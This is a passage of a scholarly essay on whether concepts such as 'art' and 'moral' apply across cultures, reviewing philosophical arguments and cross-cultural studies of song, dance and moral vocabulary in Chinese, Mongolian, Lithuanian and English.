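Some scholars argue that a people has no art because nobody there has a concept of art. Others argue that a people must have a concept of art because they have art. Lopes (2007), in *Art Without "Art"*, points out that both sides assume that wherever there is art, somebody has the concept. Lopes thinks this assumption is probably false.

In *Attempting Art*, Xhignesse (2016) sets out the reasoning and amends it. An activity is "concept-dependent" if nobody can do it without having a concept of it. To test whether making art is concept-dependent, suppose that someone without the concept of art makes a work of art. Lopes describes two ways this could happen.

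A person can make something without intending to in two ways. In the first, she tries to make one thing, fails, and by failing makes another. Xhignesse's example is a beginner in a canoe who attempts one paddle stroke, bungles it, and performs a different one. Lopes calls this making something accidentally. In the second, she makes what she meant to make, and it also happens to be something else. For example, a medieval painter sets out to make a devotional image for a church wall and does so. If the image also meets whatever conditions there are for being art, he has made art "incidentally", without any idea of art in the modern sense.

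Xhignesse accepts incidental art but rejects accidental art. Most philosophers hold that art, unlike the patter of rain on a roof, must come from somebody's intention. The church painter's image meets this condition because he intended to make it as it is. The product of a bungled plan does not, because nobody intended it under any description. Making some things still requires having the concept of them. Lopes concedes that nobody could build a car or a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) while meaning to build something else, because nothing else is similar enough.

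The beginnings of art are another reason to doubt that art requires a concept of art. In Akkach, Chinn and colleagues' *How Do Cross-Cultural Studies Impact Upon the Conventional Definition of Art?* (2018), the philosopher Stephen Davies argues that the first people to make art could not have thought of it as art, because the public practice had to exist before anyone could name it. Anyone who thinks art does require the concept would have to say that the earliest cave paintings are not art, or that the practice and the concept somehow began together.

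Lopes's argument weakens both sides. A critic cannot infer from a missing concept of art that the art is missing too, so the third line of the inference does not follow from the second. But showing that a people carve with great skill and criticise each other's carving does not show that they think of it as art. Xhignesse counts Dutton among those who had made the shared assumption. An ethnographer therefore needs separate evidence for what people make and for how they think of it.

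The argument also removes one reason for denying that a particular carving is art, but it doesn't establish that the carving is art. George Dickie's institutional theory would restore that reason, because it defines an artwork as something a person makes for presentation to an "artworld" public, and requires both maker and public to understand what they are doing. Xhignesse objects mainly that such theories would exclude frescoes, cathedrals and classical statues from the history of art, which will persuade only those who are sure that these things belong there.

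### A European idea

Allan holds that medieval Europe had no idea of art, and he thinks scholars who find the idea in other cultures are projecting a European one. He is puzzled that philosophers and historians who respect other cultural differences make an exception for this one.

Following Malraux, Allan holds that the European idea of art changed in the nineteenth century. Renaissance painters had created a nobler imaginary world, but by the 1860s, with religious belief in decline, that was no longer possible. Édouard Manet, whose *Olympia* appeared in 1865, made paintings that served no value outside painting itself. Once Europeans saw art as the power to create a separate world, they could find that power in objects from anywhere, and in Malraux's words "a Mexican god becomes a statue". Allan says this is why museums began to admit such objects as art around 1900.

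Allan and Lopes can both be right about most of this, because Allan describes what the makers thought, and Lopes denies that their thoughts settle what they made. Allan himself needs some gap between the two, since he holds that the Mexican god has become art although its maker had no concept of art and later viewers supplied it. Allan and Dutton do disagree, however, about whether those viewers recognised something that was already there or gave the object a new role.

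Fratto went further than Allan, arguing in *Undefining art* that because art is not universal, "there is no such thing as art in itself". But money exists even though it is not universal either.

*The cultural definition of art* (Fokt, 2017) tries to accommodate both sides by defining art relative to a cultural context, meaning a set of shared beliefs and practices. On this definition, an object is art in a context if and only if someone competent in that context has treated it as a candidate for appreciation, for reasons that people there consider good. A competent person knows the relevant beliefs and can take part in the practices. The same object may therefore be art in one context and not in another. A plain black square painted by Leonardo would not have been art in fifteenth-century Italy, because nobody there would have had a good reason to offer it for appreciation. Contexts do not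 have to follow borders, and Fokt gives modern socialists around the world as an example.

His definition makes a philosopher depend on ethnographers, which he welcomes. It also applies one outside idea everywhere, that of a candidate for appreciation, and lets only the conventions vary. The Baule figures that their owners seldom look at would test how broadly that idea applies. A figure may be art there if caring for it counts as appreciation, but it probably isn't if appreciation means contemplation.

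### True descriptions that still mislead

The last line of the inference goes wrong in a different way, because a true description can still give a false picture. Xhignesse takes an example from Shiner, in which a representative of the Alaska State Arts Council had to keep explaining to Alaska Native people that the council could support ivory carving and beadwork "as art", but not the making of kayaks or harpoons. The carvings may well be art, but their makers saw carving and kayak-making as closely connected. The council's category separated the two, and the council used it to decide who received money.

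An outsider's category can also become impossible to correct. In *Northwest Coast Indian Art* (1965), Bill Holm analysed the design of several hundred objects and worked out the principles behind them. He could not find an informant he considered qualified, and wrote that recent work from the area showed that Native craftsmen did not understand those principles. Xhignesse objects that Holm took living makers to be ignorant when they departed from the patterns he had found, though they might have been evidence against his account. Xhignesse does not object to the patterns themselves.

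Davies thinks it would be insulting to deny that other peoples have art, because art is so central to human identity. The risk of insult is a reason to be careful about denying it, but it is not evidence about what people make. In the same symposium, the historian Samer Akkach warns of the opposite danger, that generously counting other peoples' work as art can erase the difference a scholar set out to understand.

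### Whether a value is more like cooking or like marriage

Davies says it makes as much sense to credit other peoples with art as with cooking, clothing, marriage and religion. These examples differ in how much they depend on people having the concept. Someone who softens a root in hot ashes is cooking, even if she has never thought of roasting and boiling as one kind of activity. But a couple who live together are not married if nobody in their society has any idea of marriage.

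The philosopher Lydia Goehr argued that Europeans began to think of compositions as self-sufficient "works" only towards the end of the eighteenth century. Before that, composers reused passages for similar occasions, performers filled in what the notation left out, and listeners often treated the music as background. People made music without the idea of a work, but a symphony, as a fixed piece that any orchestra can repeat from the score, depends on that idea.

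Schwartz treats values as goals, so a person can act independently without valuing self-direction, his name for independent thought and action. A herder who decides each morning where to take her animals acts independently whatever she calls it, just as a person can cook without a word for cooking. But she may decide for herself only because nobody else is on the hill. To hold the value, she has to want independence in some form, though the form can be local. She might run her own herd because she wants to owe nothing to her brother-in-law, for example. She would then value self-direction incidentally, much as the church painter made art.

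The comparison with the painter is limited because what a person wants depends on how she thinks of it. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not want to marry his mother. He still married his mother, because whom he married did not depend on what he believed. Similarly, a fresco can be art even if its painter had no such description for it. But a person who wants something under one description may not want it under another. Suppose the brother-in-law offers the herder a loan that would let her run a larger herd entirely as she pleases. Someone who has labelled her "self-directed" would expect her to accept, but her own reason would lead her to refuse.

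Tradition is closer to marriage, at least as a motive. A woman who fasts every year because God commands it fits Schwartz's definition of tradition, which covers respect for the ideas of one's religion. An outsider who labels her "traditional" will correctly predict that she fasts next year. But she might reject the label, since a mere custom is something she could give up. Her neighbour no longer believes, and fasts because his grandparents did. He does keep the fast as a tradition, so he needs the idea of one. The two would behave differently only if the religious authorities moved the date. She would then follow the new rule, and he might well keep the old one.

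## Comparative databases: song, dance and morals across hundreds of societies

Researchers who want to count how many societies a category like "dance" fits usually use the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of thousands of ethnographies covering hundreds of societies. Anthropologists have indexed it paragraph by paragraph under more than 750 topics, such as "infant care", "mourning" and "cereal agriculture". A researcher can therefore collect what ethnographers have written about one subject in societies around the world.

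The archive includes a standard sample of 60 societies, one from each of 60 cultural groupings. Each society has at least 1,200 pages of material and was studied by at least one trained ethnographer who stayed for more than a year and knew the language. Because nobody chose these societies for their music or morals, they give an outsider category a fairer test than the examples Dutton chose himself for the universal features of art.

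### Song in 315 societies

For *Universality and diversity in human song* (2019), Mehr, Singh and colleagues searched the ethnographies of 315 societies for music. They found it in 309, and other documents described music among the remaining six, which included the Hazara and the Tajik. They then took 4,709 descriptions of singing from a sample of 60 societies and coded each for 66 details, such as the singer's age and the length of the song. All 60 societies had songs with words.

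"Music" here means whatever an ethnographer recognised as music, so the count shows that observers kept finding something they would call song wherever they went. It doesn't establish that the 315 peoples have a similar category themselves.

Mehr and colleagues next used a method related to factor analysis to look for details that tend to occur together, and found three dimensions. Formality separates ceremonies with instruments and large audiences from casual singing around children. Arousal separates lively events with many singers and dancing from someone singing to herself. Religiosity separates shamanic rites and funerals from events without spiritual content. Singing varied about six times as much within a typical society as between societies. The Kanuri of West Africa, for example, had the least formal singing in the sample, but a song of average formality would not have seemed odd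 to them. The three dimensions together account for only 26.6% of the variation in what the coders recorded.

The researchers also tested 20 ideas about what people do when they sing. An ethnographer mainly interested in ritual will mention ritual near songs by chance, so they compared passages about song with random passages from the same documents. The topic "dance" came up 1,499 times in the song passages, against about 431 expected by chance. Fourteen of the 20 ideas held up both in the archive's topics and in a keyword search, and the other six held up in only one. As a check, the researchers tried unrelated topics such as polygamy and domestic animals, and only cereal agriculture appeared near songs more often than expected.

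One of the 20 ideas was that people perceive music as art. The archive has no topic for that, so the team could only count English words such as "art" and "creation", which were somewhat more common near descriptions of songs than elsewhere. These counts are evidence of how ethnographers write, but we can learn little from them about what the singers thought they were doing.

To study the sound of the music, Mehr and colleagues chose four types of song in advance: dance songs, lullabies, healing songs and love songs. They looked for one recording of each type from each of 30 regions and found 118 of the 120, from 86 societies. On a website, 29,357 visitors listened to randomly chosen recordings and guessed the type. They were right 42.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They did best with dance songs (54.4%), followed by lullabies (45.6%) and healing songs (43.3%), and were barely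 better than chance with love songs (26.2%). An algorithm trained on 29 regions and tested on the remaining one, with each region held out in turn, was right 50.8% of the time. The types differ in sound; dance songs, for instance, tend to be faster and more strongly accented than lullabies.

This is the best evidence that an outsider category can pick out something real in societies that had no part in defining it. The design didn't require lullabies from different continents to sound alike, so the test could have failed. Mehr and colleagues caution that they don't know whether listeners without much exposure to Western music could do the same.

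Two other results in the paper give less support to the four types. Of the 4,709 written descriptions, 2,821 (60%) matched either none of the types or more than one. When an algorithm sorted the recordings into four groups by melodic and rhythmic complexity, without using the type labels, the groups did not reliably match any of the types. So a song's sound helps to predict which of the four types it belongs to, but grouping songs by those two main differences in sound would not have produced this list.

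### A people without dancing

Mehr and colleagues concluded that "people in all societies dance". In 2025 one of them, Manvir Singh, and Kim Hill, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, reported an exception, the Northern Aché of Paraguay. According to ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025), Hill had contacted Singh and his co-authors to tell them that the Northern Aché did not seem to fit their conclusion.

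Hill spent 122 months among the Northern Aché between 1977 and 2020, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Dance and Lullabies May Not Be Human Universals After All*. He learned their language, ate with them and listened to their gossip and crying children. Tarita (2025), in *This Indigenous Group Doesn’t Sing to Babies or Dance*, adds that Hill and his colleagues spent thousands of hours tracking what women and infants did. They never saw any dancing, or anyone singing to a baby. Apart from church singing, which missionaries introduced, adults sing alone, the men mostly about hunting and the women mostly about dead relatives. Parents calm their babies with tickling, playful talk and funny faces.

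A practice may be missing from an archive only because nobody recorded it. Mehr and colleagues had this problem with lullabies in particular, because ethnographers often left out the relevant details. Hill spent ten years there in all, so his report is much stronger evidence that the practice was absent.

Hill's finding is also different from finding that a language lacks a word. He was watching what people did, so a mother singing to her baby would have counted whatever the Aché called it. The Mixtec of Jamiltepec, by contrast, had no separate word for something they did at every festival. A Northern Aché man might know what dancing is, since the Southern Aché do it, and still never dance. Hill could report the absence only by using his own category, much as Harris needed his own figures to learn what was happening to the calves.

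Singh and Hill think the Northern Aché once had dance and lullabies and lost them. Their ancestors' population fell sharply at times, and they also lost shamanism, farming and the ability to make fire, so they now keep burning sticks alight. According to Nautilus' *This Plaintive Song Is from a Land Without Lullabies*, genetic analysis suggests they are related to earlier farming communities whose other descendants have both dance and lullabies. The loss may also be more recent. Puberty ceremonies and hunting magic disappeared when the Northern Aché settled on reservations, and some elders can still describe them.

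On either account, people may be born with a capacity for dancing and still need to learn it from others. Singh, who had supported the universal claim, told UC Davis that cultural transmission matters much more than he had suspected.

The Northern Aché are not in the sample of 60. If one society in fifty had no dancing, a random sample of 60 would include none of them about 30% of the time. A sample of that size can show that something is very common, but not that it is universal.

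### Seven morals in 60 societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used the same 60 societies to test a list of morals. They took the list from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the best choice for each person depends on what others choose. On their theory, morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and each kind of problem produces its own moral:

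- helping your family, because relatives share genes
- loyalty to your group, because people gain by coordinating
- reciprocity, which keeps others from taking without giving
- bravery, which can settle a conflict by showing who is stronger
- respect for superiors, which settles it when the weaker side gives way
- fairness, meaning that rivals divide what they are fighting over
- respect for property, meaning that whoever had it first keeps it

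The researchers gathered 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. For each paragraph and each moral, a coder decided whether the text presented the behaviour as good, bad, or neither. A bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as good. Two researchers coded everything, and a third person, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. The three then discussed their disagreements until they had resolved them all.

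This produced 962 judgements, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated. Curry and colleagues read this as one moral overriding another, and seven other paragraphs on the Chuuk record approval of respecting property.

The coders were free to mark any of the seven as bad, so the near-unanimous result is evidence against the view that a society might condemn almost anything, although counting a phrase like "family loyalty" as approval contributed to that result. The claim that every society holds all seven has less support. The average society had evidence for 4.4 of them. Property was the most common, found in 90% of societies, and fairness the least, found in 15%. Curry and colleagues think the gaps come from incomplete records, since societies with more paragraphs in the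 archive tended to show more of the morals. That is plausible, but it means the claim that societies hold the morals missing from their records is an extrapolation.

Fairness was rare partly because of how the authors defined it. Before the discussions, the third coder's agreement with them on fairness was 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The third coder had been counting sharing in general. The authors wanted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, and they rejected 148 paragraphs that the third coder had accepted. They acknowledge "ample praise" for sharing in the ethnographies, but they often couldn't code it because the text did not say whether people were sharing with relatives, their group or friends, which the theory treats as separate morals. Many of the people described may have thought of sharing as a single value. If so, the list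 split it, as "dance" splits the Mixtec *yaa*, and much of the praise for it was left out of the results.

### Counting words in 256 societies

Coding by hand is slow, so to cover the rest of the archive, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, built a dictionary of words for the same seven morals and had a computer count them. They replaced bravery with heroism, a category that also included generosity. They and five colleagues who already knew the theory listed words for following or breaking each moral. They then added related words from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, and removed the ones that didn't belong. "Give-and-take" counts towards reciprocity, "gallant" towards heroism and "split the difference" towards fairness.

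The computer scored each paragraph by the percentage of its words that were in each part of the dictionary. Alfano and colleagues ran it on 9,653 paragraphs that the archive files under ethics, from 256 societies. Most scores were zero, and even family words made up less than 1% of the text on average. They used the hand-coded paragraphs to work out which scores suggested that a moral was present, which gave these shares of societies:

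| Moral | 60 societies, coded by hand | The same 60, by dictionary | All 256, by dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery or heroism | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The middle columns show that, for most of the morals, the dictionary found far more cases than the people who had read the paragraphs. Alfano and colleagues report that it was right about 80% of the time, but that figure overstates how well it worked. Of 2,436 paragraphs from the original 60 societies, the human coders had found family morals in 138. The dictionary picked out 579, of which 110 were correct. A program that answered "no" for every paragraph would have been right about 94% of the time.

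The authors report these errors and argue that the dictionary probably overestimates by about as much in the other 196 societies, so the true shares there should be close to those in the first 60. Nobody has checked this by coding the other societies by hand, which they suggest as a next step. Ethnographers everywhere write "brother" and "clan", so their texts would score similarly whether or not the people they describe valued their brothers.

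A word count also doesn't distinguish praise from blame, so "Helping your family is morally good" and "helping your family is morally bad" get the same score. Alfano and colleagues think this matters little, because the hand coders had found approval in 961 of 962 cases. But the second study then depends on the first for its main point, so it extends the earlier result more than it independently tests it. Alfano and colleagues built the dictionary before ChatGPT came out, and they recommend that future studies use language models, which other researchers already use to label new text by value.

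### Looking for an eighth moral

Of the 3,460 paragraphs that Curry and colleagues collected on ethics and norms, 2,699 contained no usable judgement about any of the seven morals. Some of these probably contain no moral judgement. But the researchers mention finding praise or blame for hard work, honesty, chastity, hospitality, gossip and some forms of purity, as well as rules about what gods and ancestors expect. The coding sheet had columns only for the seven morals, so none of these could be recorded as an eighth. The dictionary has the same limit. It can be used to measure how much reciprocity appears in a text, but it has no category for honesty as a separate moral.

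The psychologist Paul Bloom raised this objection in a comment published with the first study. He wrote that to show that morality is cooperation, one has to show both that people moralise cooperation and that they don't moralise other things. His examples of other things people do moralise were sex, the treatment of the dead and hitting someone. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the Indian prohibition on killing cows, and the philosopher David Wong added Confucian rituals, which people admire partly for the performer's grace.

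Curry and colleagues agreed that a moral unrelated to cooperation would count against the theory, but doubted that these were examples. They argued that rules about corpses protect others from disease, and that infidelity breaks an exchange between partners. They added that Hindus may protect cows out of gratitude, because they see the cow as a mother or a symbol of the group, or because cattle display wealth.

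Any of these explanations could be right. But if one rule about cows can come under family, group, reciprocity or display, it is hard to think of a rule that the theory could not classify. The reply is more convincing where it makes a prediction. Curry and colleagues expect people to moralise disgust only where it helps to solve a problem of cooperation, so avoiding rotten food should never be a moral matter. Researchers could test this by looking for a society where it is.

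Fitouchi, André and Baumard examine a large group of apparent exceptions, societies that condemn gluttony, alcohol, and even music and dance, and that praise sobriety, modesty and piety. They argue that this puritanical morality also serves cooperation. If they are right, these societies don't contradict the general theory, but the list of seven morals may still be too short, because temperance could help people cooperate and still be a separate moral. Showing that every item on a list is real does not show that the list is complete, and this is also true of Schwartz's ten values.

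The seven categories can also split what people hold as a single moral. Alfano and colleagues describe filial piety as a "moral molecule" made of family and deference. Their example comes from a Palestinian village where people considered filial piety a religious duty and disobeying parents a sin. Religion is not one of the seven categories, so the analysis leaves out the reason the villagers gave.

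### Whose descriptions the archive holds

Alfano and colleagues point out that the archive consists of descriptions of other people's morals, mostly in English, and that researchers can't use it to compare the old with the young or the rich with the poor. They would like researchers to study sermons, speeches and first-person accounts with the same questions. Mehr and colleagues checked whether an ethnographer's sex or academic field had affected the results and found no sign that either had. That check can't detect a habit that nearly all ethnographers share, such as classifying what they see under English words.

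When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found several that seemed to contradict the list. The Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal. They explain such cases as competition between morals, with courage outweighing property. That seems right for daring theft, but it works less well for the !Kung of southern Africa. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of brave masculinity, and take great healers as their heroes. A !Kung healer may well be brave in some other way, but the ethnographer doesn't mention it.

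Two ethnographers of the Navajo contradict each other. One wrote that the Navajo expect people to repay every debt and to keep favours in balance. The other wrote that the Navajo have no idea of a moral obligation to reciprocate, and that help given in return is a new act of good will. He recalled a Navajo man who had thanked him by saying, "Thanks, you can do it again some day." He mentions reciprocation and gratitude repeatedly in order to deny the obligation, so counting such words would not help decide between the two accounts.

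## Experiments on whether "moral" has an equivalent in other languages

The ethnographies in the archive describe other people's morals in English, so a reader often can't tell whether those people had a word like "moral" or what it covered. Some psychologists and philosophers have asked people directly, in Chinese, Mongolian and Lithuanian as well as English, which actions they would call immoral. Their work is the closest test of the comparison with art because they studied whether other languages have an equivalent of "moral" and whether it covers the same things, as ethnographers did with "art".

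The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that English speakers mistake distinctions in their own language for features of human nature. *On folk conceptions of mind* (Wierzbicka, 2006) points out that the English "mind" is mainly for thinking and knowing, while the Japanese *kokoro* and the Korean *maum* also have to do with feeling, wanting and choosing between good and bad. *Moral sense* (Wierzbicka, 2007) examines the phrase "moral sense", which scientists such as Richard Dawkins use for something all humans evolved. Spanish, German and Chinese have no such expression, and English had none until the "British moralists" Shaftesbury, Hutcheson and Hume invented it. The missing phrase is weak evidence for her argument by itself, since Spanish and German speakers talk about morals without it.

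In *Delineating the Moral Domain*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2012) notes from Wierzbicka's work that every language has words for "ought", "good" and "bad", but some have none for "moral". He later suggested that morality is a historical invention, reasoning that if people everywhere naturally separated moral rules from other rules, every language would have words for the difference. But as with art, it isn't safe to infer that people lack a concept because they lack a word for it.

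Machery, Stephen Stich and Joseph Henrich therefore designed a questionnaire to find out how people sort rules. One of its 20 statements is that many Americans think fair-skinned people should use sunscreen on the beach, and another is that many Kuna people in Panama think thieves should have their hands cut off. Participants say whether they agree, and then whether their own judgement is moral or of some other kind. If people separate moral from non-moral rules, their answers to the second question should form two main clusters. Machery has since reported that Americans drew a sharp line between the two and that Indian participants did not seem to. But the second question contains the word "moral", so anyone translating it into a language without that word has to choose a substitute, which may affect the result.

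### Hitting a child and wearing pyjamas to school

Western psychologists usually explain "moral" by contrasting it with "conventional". The contrast comes from Elliot Turiel, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes his experiments. He asked young children whether acts such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school would still be wrong if the teacher allowed them, or if they happened at another school. By the age of four, most children said that hitting would be wrong in either case, but that the rules about things like pyjamas could change. Turiel concluded that moral rules concern harm, justice and rights.

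Richard Shweder and his colleagues asked similar questions in the Indian temple city of Bhubaneswar. Hindu participants thought it seriously wrong for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, and they answered the follow-up questions as the children in Turiel's studies had answered about hitting. Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel replied that the Hindus believed eating the chicken would keep the father's soul from salvation. On his account, both groups objected to harm and disagreed only about what causes it.

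Jonathan Haidt then told participants stories in which nobody seemed to be hurt, such as one about a family eating their dog after a car had killed it, and asked whether anyone had been harmed. People in Recife, in north-eastern Brazil, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral offences. But the gap between richer and poorer participants was much larger than the gap between cities, so a developer who sorted raters by country would miss most of the class difference.

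### What students in five cities called immoral

Turiel, Shweder and Haidt all chose the acts that participants judged. In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) instead asked about 600 university students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing to give their own examples by completing the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". The Chinese version used *mei daode*, a variant of *bu daode*, the standard translation of "immoral".

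The students gave 1,259 examples, which the researchers sorted into 46 categories. Stealing was the most common answer in Vancouver and Melbourne, and killing was in the top ten in both. In Shanghai the most common answers were littering and spitting on the street. Beijing's list began with neglecting one's duty to parents, breaking laws or public rules, betrayal and adultery. Almost nobody in China mentioned killing. The frequencies in Vancouver and Melbourne correlated at 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match, and those in Vancouver and Shanghai at 0.07. Beijing and Shanghai correlated at only 0.46, so even students in the two mainland cities had fairly different ideas of a typical immoral person.

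People might simply not have thought of killing, so in a second study the researchers gave 480 students 26 of these behaviours. For each one, participants chose between "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" and "not wrong at all". These are the percentages who chose "immoral":

| Behaviour | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitting on the street | 11% | 42% | 70% |
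| Swearing loudly in public | 16% | 35% | 75% |
| Disrespecting one's parents | 30% | 59% | 74% |
| Reading someone's diary | 63% | 81% | 83% |
| Cheating on one's spouse | 83% | 92% | 79% |
| Stealing | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% |

The figures for spitting and killing, the paper's best-known result, are easy to misread because the 58% of students in Beijing who did not call killing immoral all still said it was wrong. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students consider killing too extreme for morality and a matter for the law. In the Confucian tradition, people develop good character through courteous behaviour in daily life, and criminal law is for those who fall far below that standard. The table also shows that *bu daode* covers much more than bad manners. The behaviour that students in Beijing most often called immoral was reading someone's diary,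 followed by betraying a friend and cheating on a spouse.

The third study tested whether people connect the word with harm or with being uncivilised. The researchers asked 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese to sort the same behaviours and then rate each for harmfulness and incivility on six-point scales. Americans rated the behaviours they themselves had called immoral 1.65 points more harmful and 0.69 points more uncivilised than those they had called merely wrong. For Chinese participants, the difference was larger for incivility (0.84 points) than for harm (0.36 points).

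This study also answers an objection like Turiel's, that Chinese participants might condemn spitting because they think it does more harm than Americans do. The two groups largely agreed about which behaviours were harmful (their average ratings correlated at 0.80). But the share of participants who called a behaviour immoral correlated strongly with its harmfulness among Americans (0.92) and only weakly among Chinese participants (0.27).

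### "Immoral" and "uncultured"

If *bu daode* is closely tied to incivility, Chinese may not separate morals from manners as English does. Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius tested this in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming* (2018) using free-listing, an anthropological method in which people write down whatever examples come to mind. They asked 349 people in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania for at least five examples. Some listed immoral behaviours and others listed uncultured ones (*bu wenming* in Chinese).

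The two Chinese lists shared seven of their ten most frequent answers, and the top three on both were being loud, littering and spitting. The two American lists shared only stealing, and the two Lithuanian lists shared three answers. Killing appeared on 82% of American participants' lists of immoral acts and 38% of Lithuanian participants' lists, but only one Chinese participant mentioned it.

The researchers also compared 39 frequent answers one by one. Stealing, for example, was on 78% of the American "immoral" lists and 12% of the "uncultured" ones, a gap of 66 percentage points. The median gap was 6.7 points for Americans, 8.9 for Lithuanians and 1.8 for Chinese. On a scale from 0 (one country's gaps were no larger than another's overall) to 1 (every one of them was larger), the American gaps scored 0.39 and the Lithuanian gaps 0.48 against the Chinese gaps. Unlike the overlap in the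 top tens, this measure counts an answer that hardly anyone gave as agreement between the two words, so it probably makes the Chinese words look closer than they are. Hardly anyone in China mentioned picking one's nose, for instance, so its gap there is close to zero.

The American result also depends on which English word the researchers chose. "Uncultured" made people think of swearing, farting and burping. Buchtel and colleagues had asked about "uncivilized" behaviour instead, and the more uncivilized an act seemed to Americans, the more of them called it immoral (a correlation of 0.75). English speakers thus distinguish morality sharply from table manners, but much less from civilized conduct in general.

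Dranseika and colleagues then looked for a better Chinese match for "immoral". The 52 people asked about *bu lunli*, which scholars often translate as "unethical", mostly listed offences against particular people, such as insults, fighting, adultery and neglect of parents. The 58 people asked about *bu hefa*, "illegal", most often listed stealing, rape and killing. Four of the ten most common answers for *bu hefa* were also in the American top ten for "immoral", compared with two for *bu lunli*. English "immoral" therefore seems to cover several things that Chinese speakers have separate words for, much as "dance" covers *raqs*, *dabke* and *samāʿ*.

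The three researchers criticise treating *daode* as a plain translation of "moral". *Daode* combines *dao*, a road or way, with *de*, often translated as virtue or power. Early Confucian writers connected both with *li*, a word that covers ritual, custom, etiquette and proper conduct. In an earlier article, *"Bu daode" Behavior in China and West*, Silius, Berniūnas and Dranseika (2017) complained that scholars usually start from the English word and ask what the Chinese consider moral, but hardly ever start from *daode* and ask what Americans would put under it.

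### A Mongolian word for morality

Early in the Soviet period, translators coined a Mongolian word for morality, *yos surtakhuun*, as an equivalent for the European term, which had reached them through Russian. They combined *yos*, the proper Mongolian way of doing things, with *surtakhuun*, things that people have been taught. Japan acquired *bijutsu*, its word for art, in much the same way. *Yos surtakhuun* now appears freely in newspapers and children's books.

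Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, asked 95 people, most of them students at the National University of Mongolia, to list actions that were either *yos surtakhuun* or its opposite. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Respect was the most common positive answer, named by 41% of participants, and disrespect was the most common negative one, named by 33%. Respect also extends to nature, whose spirit masters people should not disturb. Another frequent answer was *gai bolokh*, which roughly means being a burden or nuisance to others, while only two people mentioned killing.

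The lists had only about three items each, perhaps because the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire, so they mostly show what people thought of first. Berniūnas suggests that respect may underlie other answers too, since a Mongolian friend told him that lying is also a way to disrespect someone. That may be true, but an American could also call lying a kind of harm. Almost any rule can fit into a broad enough category, as the protection of cows fit into the list of seven cooperative morals. Berniūnas concludes that "moral" is too culturally biased for comparative research, and that psychologists who mean a sense of fairness should say so.

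### Leaving the word out

All of these results concern how people use a word. Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) instead gave 566 students in Shenyang, in north-eastern China, short stories about someone's behaviour, without using the word *daode*. Each student read three of the 21 stories and answered three questions based on Turiel's: whether the behaviour was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if their society and the people they respected thought it was fine, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everybody thought it was fine. The researchers counted three answers of "wrong" as a strong conviction.

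Harmful acts were among those most likely to produce a strong conviction. Of the students, 95% had a strong conviction about teasing a disabled person, and 91% about running over a squirrel on purpose. The lists of *bu daode* acts gave little sign of this, since they rarely include harm to others. But 87% also had a strong conviction about spitting at a bus stop, and 67% about swearing on the phone in a restaurant full of children. The students then rated possible reasons why each act was wrong. Across all the stories, the rating for "uncultured" was the best predictor of a strong conviction, followed by the rating for harm.

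The same three researchers also asked Americans and Lithuanians the question. *Moralization East and West* reports in its abstract that Chinese participants were slightly stricter than the others about the usual moral offences, and that only they strongly moralised uncultured behaviour. So *bu daode* reflects Chinese views on public manners fairly accurately but is misleading about their views on harm.

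The Shenyang study also matters for lists of values, because the Chinese students judged two stories about purity very differently. Most of the study's stories came from a set that American participants had judged to be clear examples of the concerns in Moral Foundations Theory. In one purity story, a woman wore revealing clothes, and only 5% of the students had a strong conviction that she was doing wrong. In another, a cook didn't wash his hands after using the toilet, and 82% had a strong conviction that he was doing wrong. A researcher who had used only the first story might have concluded that these students cared little about purity.

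### How different the words really are

There is a good case that "moral" and *daode* are close enough for most purposes. Buchtel and colleagues asked 16 bilingual students in Hong Kong to translate "immoral", and 15 wrote *bu daode*, while the other wrote a variation of it. Another 31 all chose *bu daode* over a word closer to "evil". Silius and colleagues, who reject the translation, acknowledge "significant overlaps and resemblances". But bilinguals who have learned that two words correspond may not notice where they differ, and a choice between two options can only show which is the better translation.

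Free-listing also exaggerates the difference. One of 57 people in China listed killing as *bu daode*, but when Buchtel and colleagues asked about killing directly, 42% in Beijing said it was *bu daode*. Similarly, someone asked for examples of art will probably name a painting before a song, even if they consider songs art too.

Another objection is that these findings are only about words. When a reviewer raised it, Dranseika and colleagues answered that psychologists have long used free-listing to study concepts, and that their own experiments without the word had similar results. The two methods did agree about manners, but the experiments also showed a concern about harm that was mostly missing from the lists. Buchtel and colleagues themselves think it would be strange if people in China shunned a murderer less than someone who spits. They also cite research in which people's moral conviction,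 measured with the same Chinese word, predicted support for ostracism about equally well in China and the United States.

### Asking a rater in Mandarin

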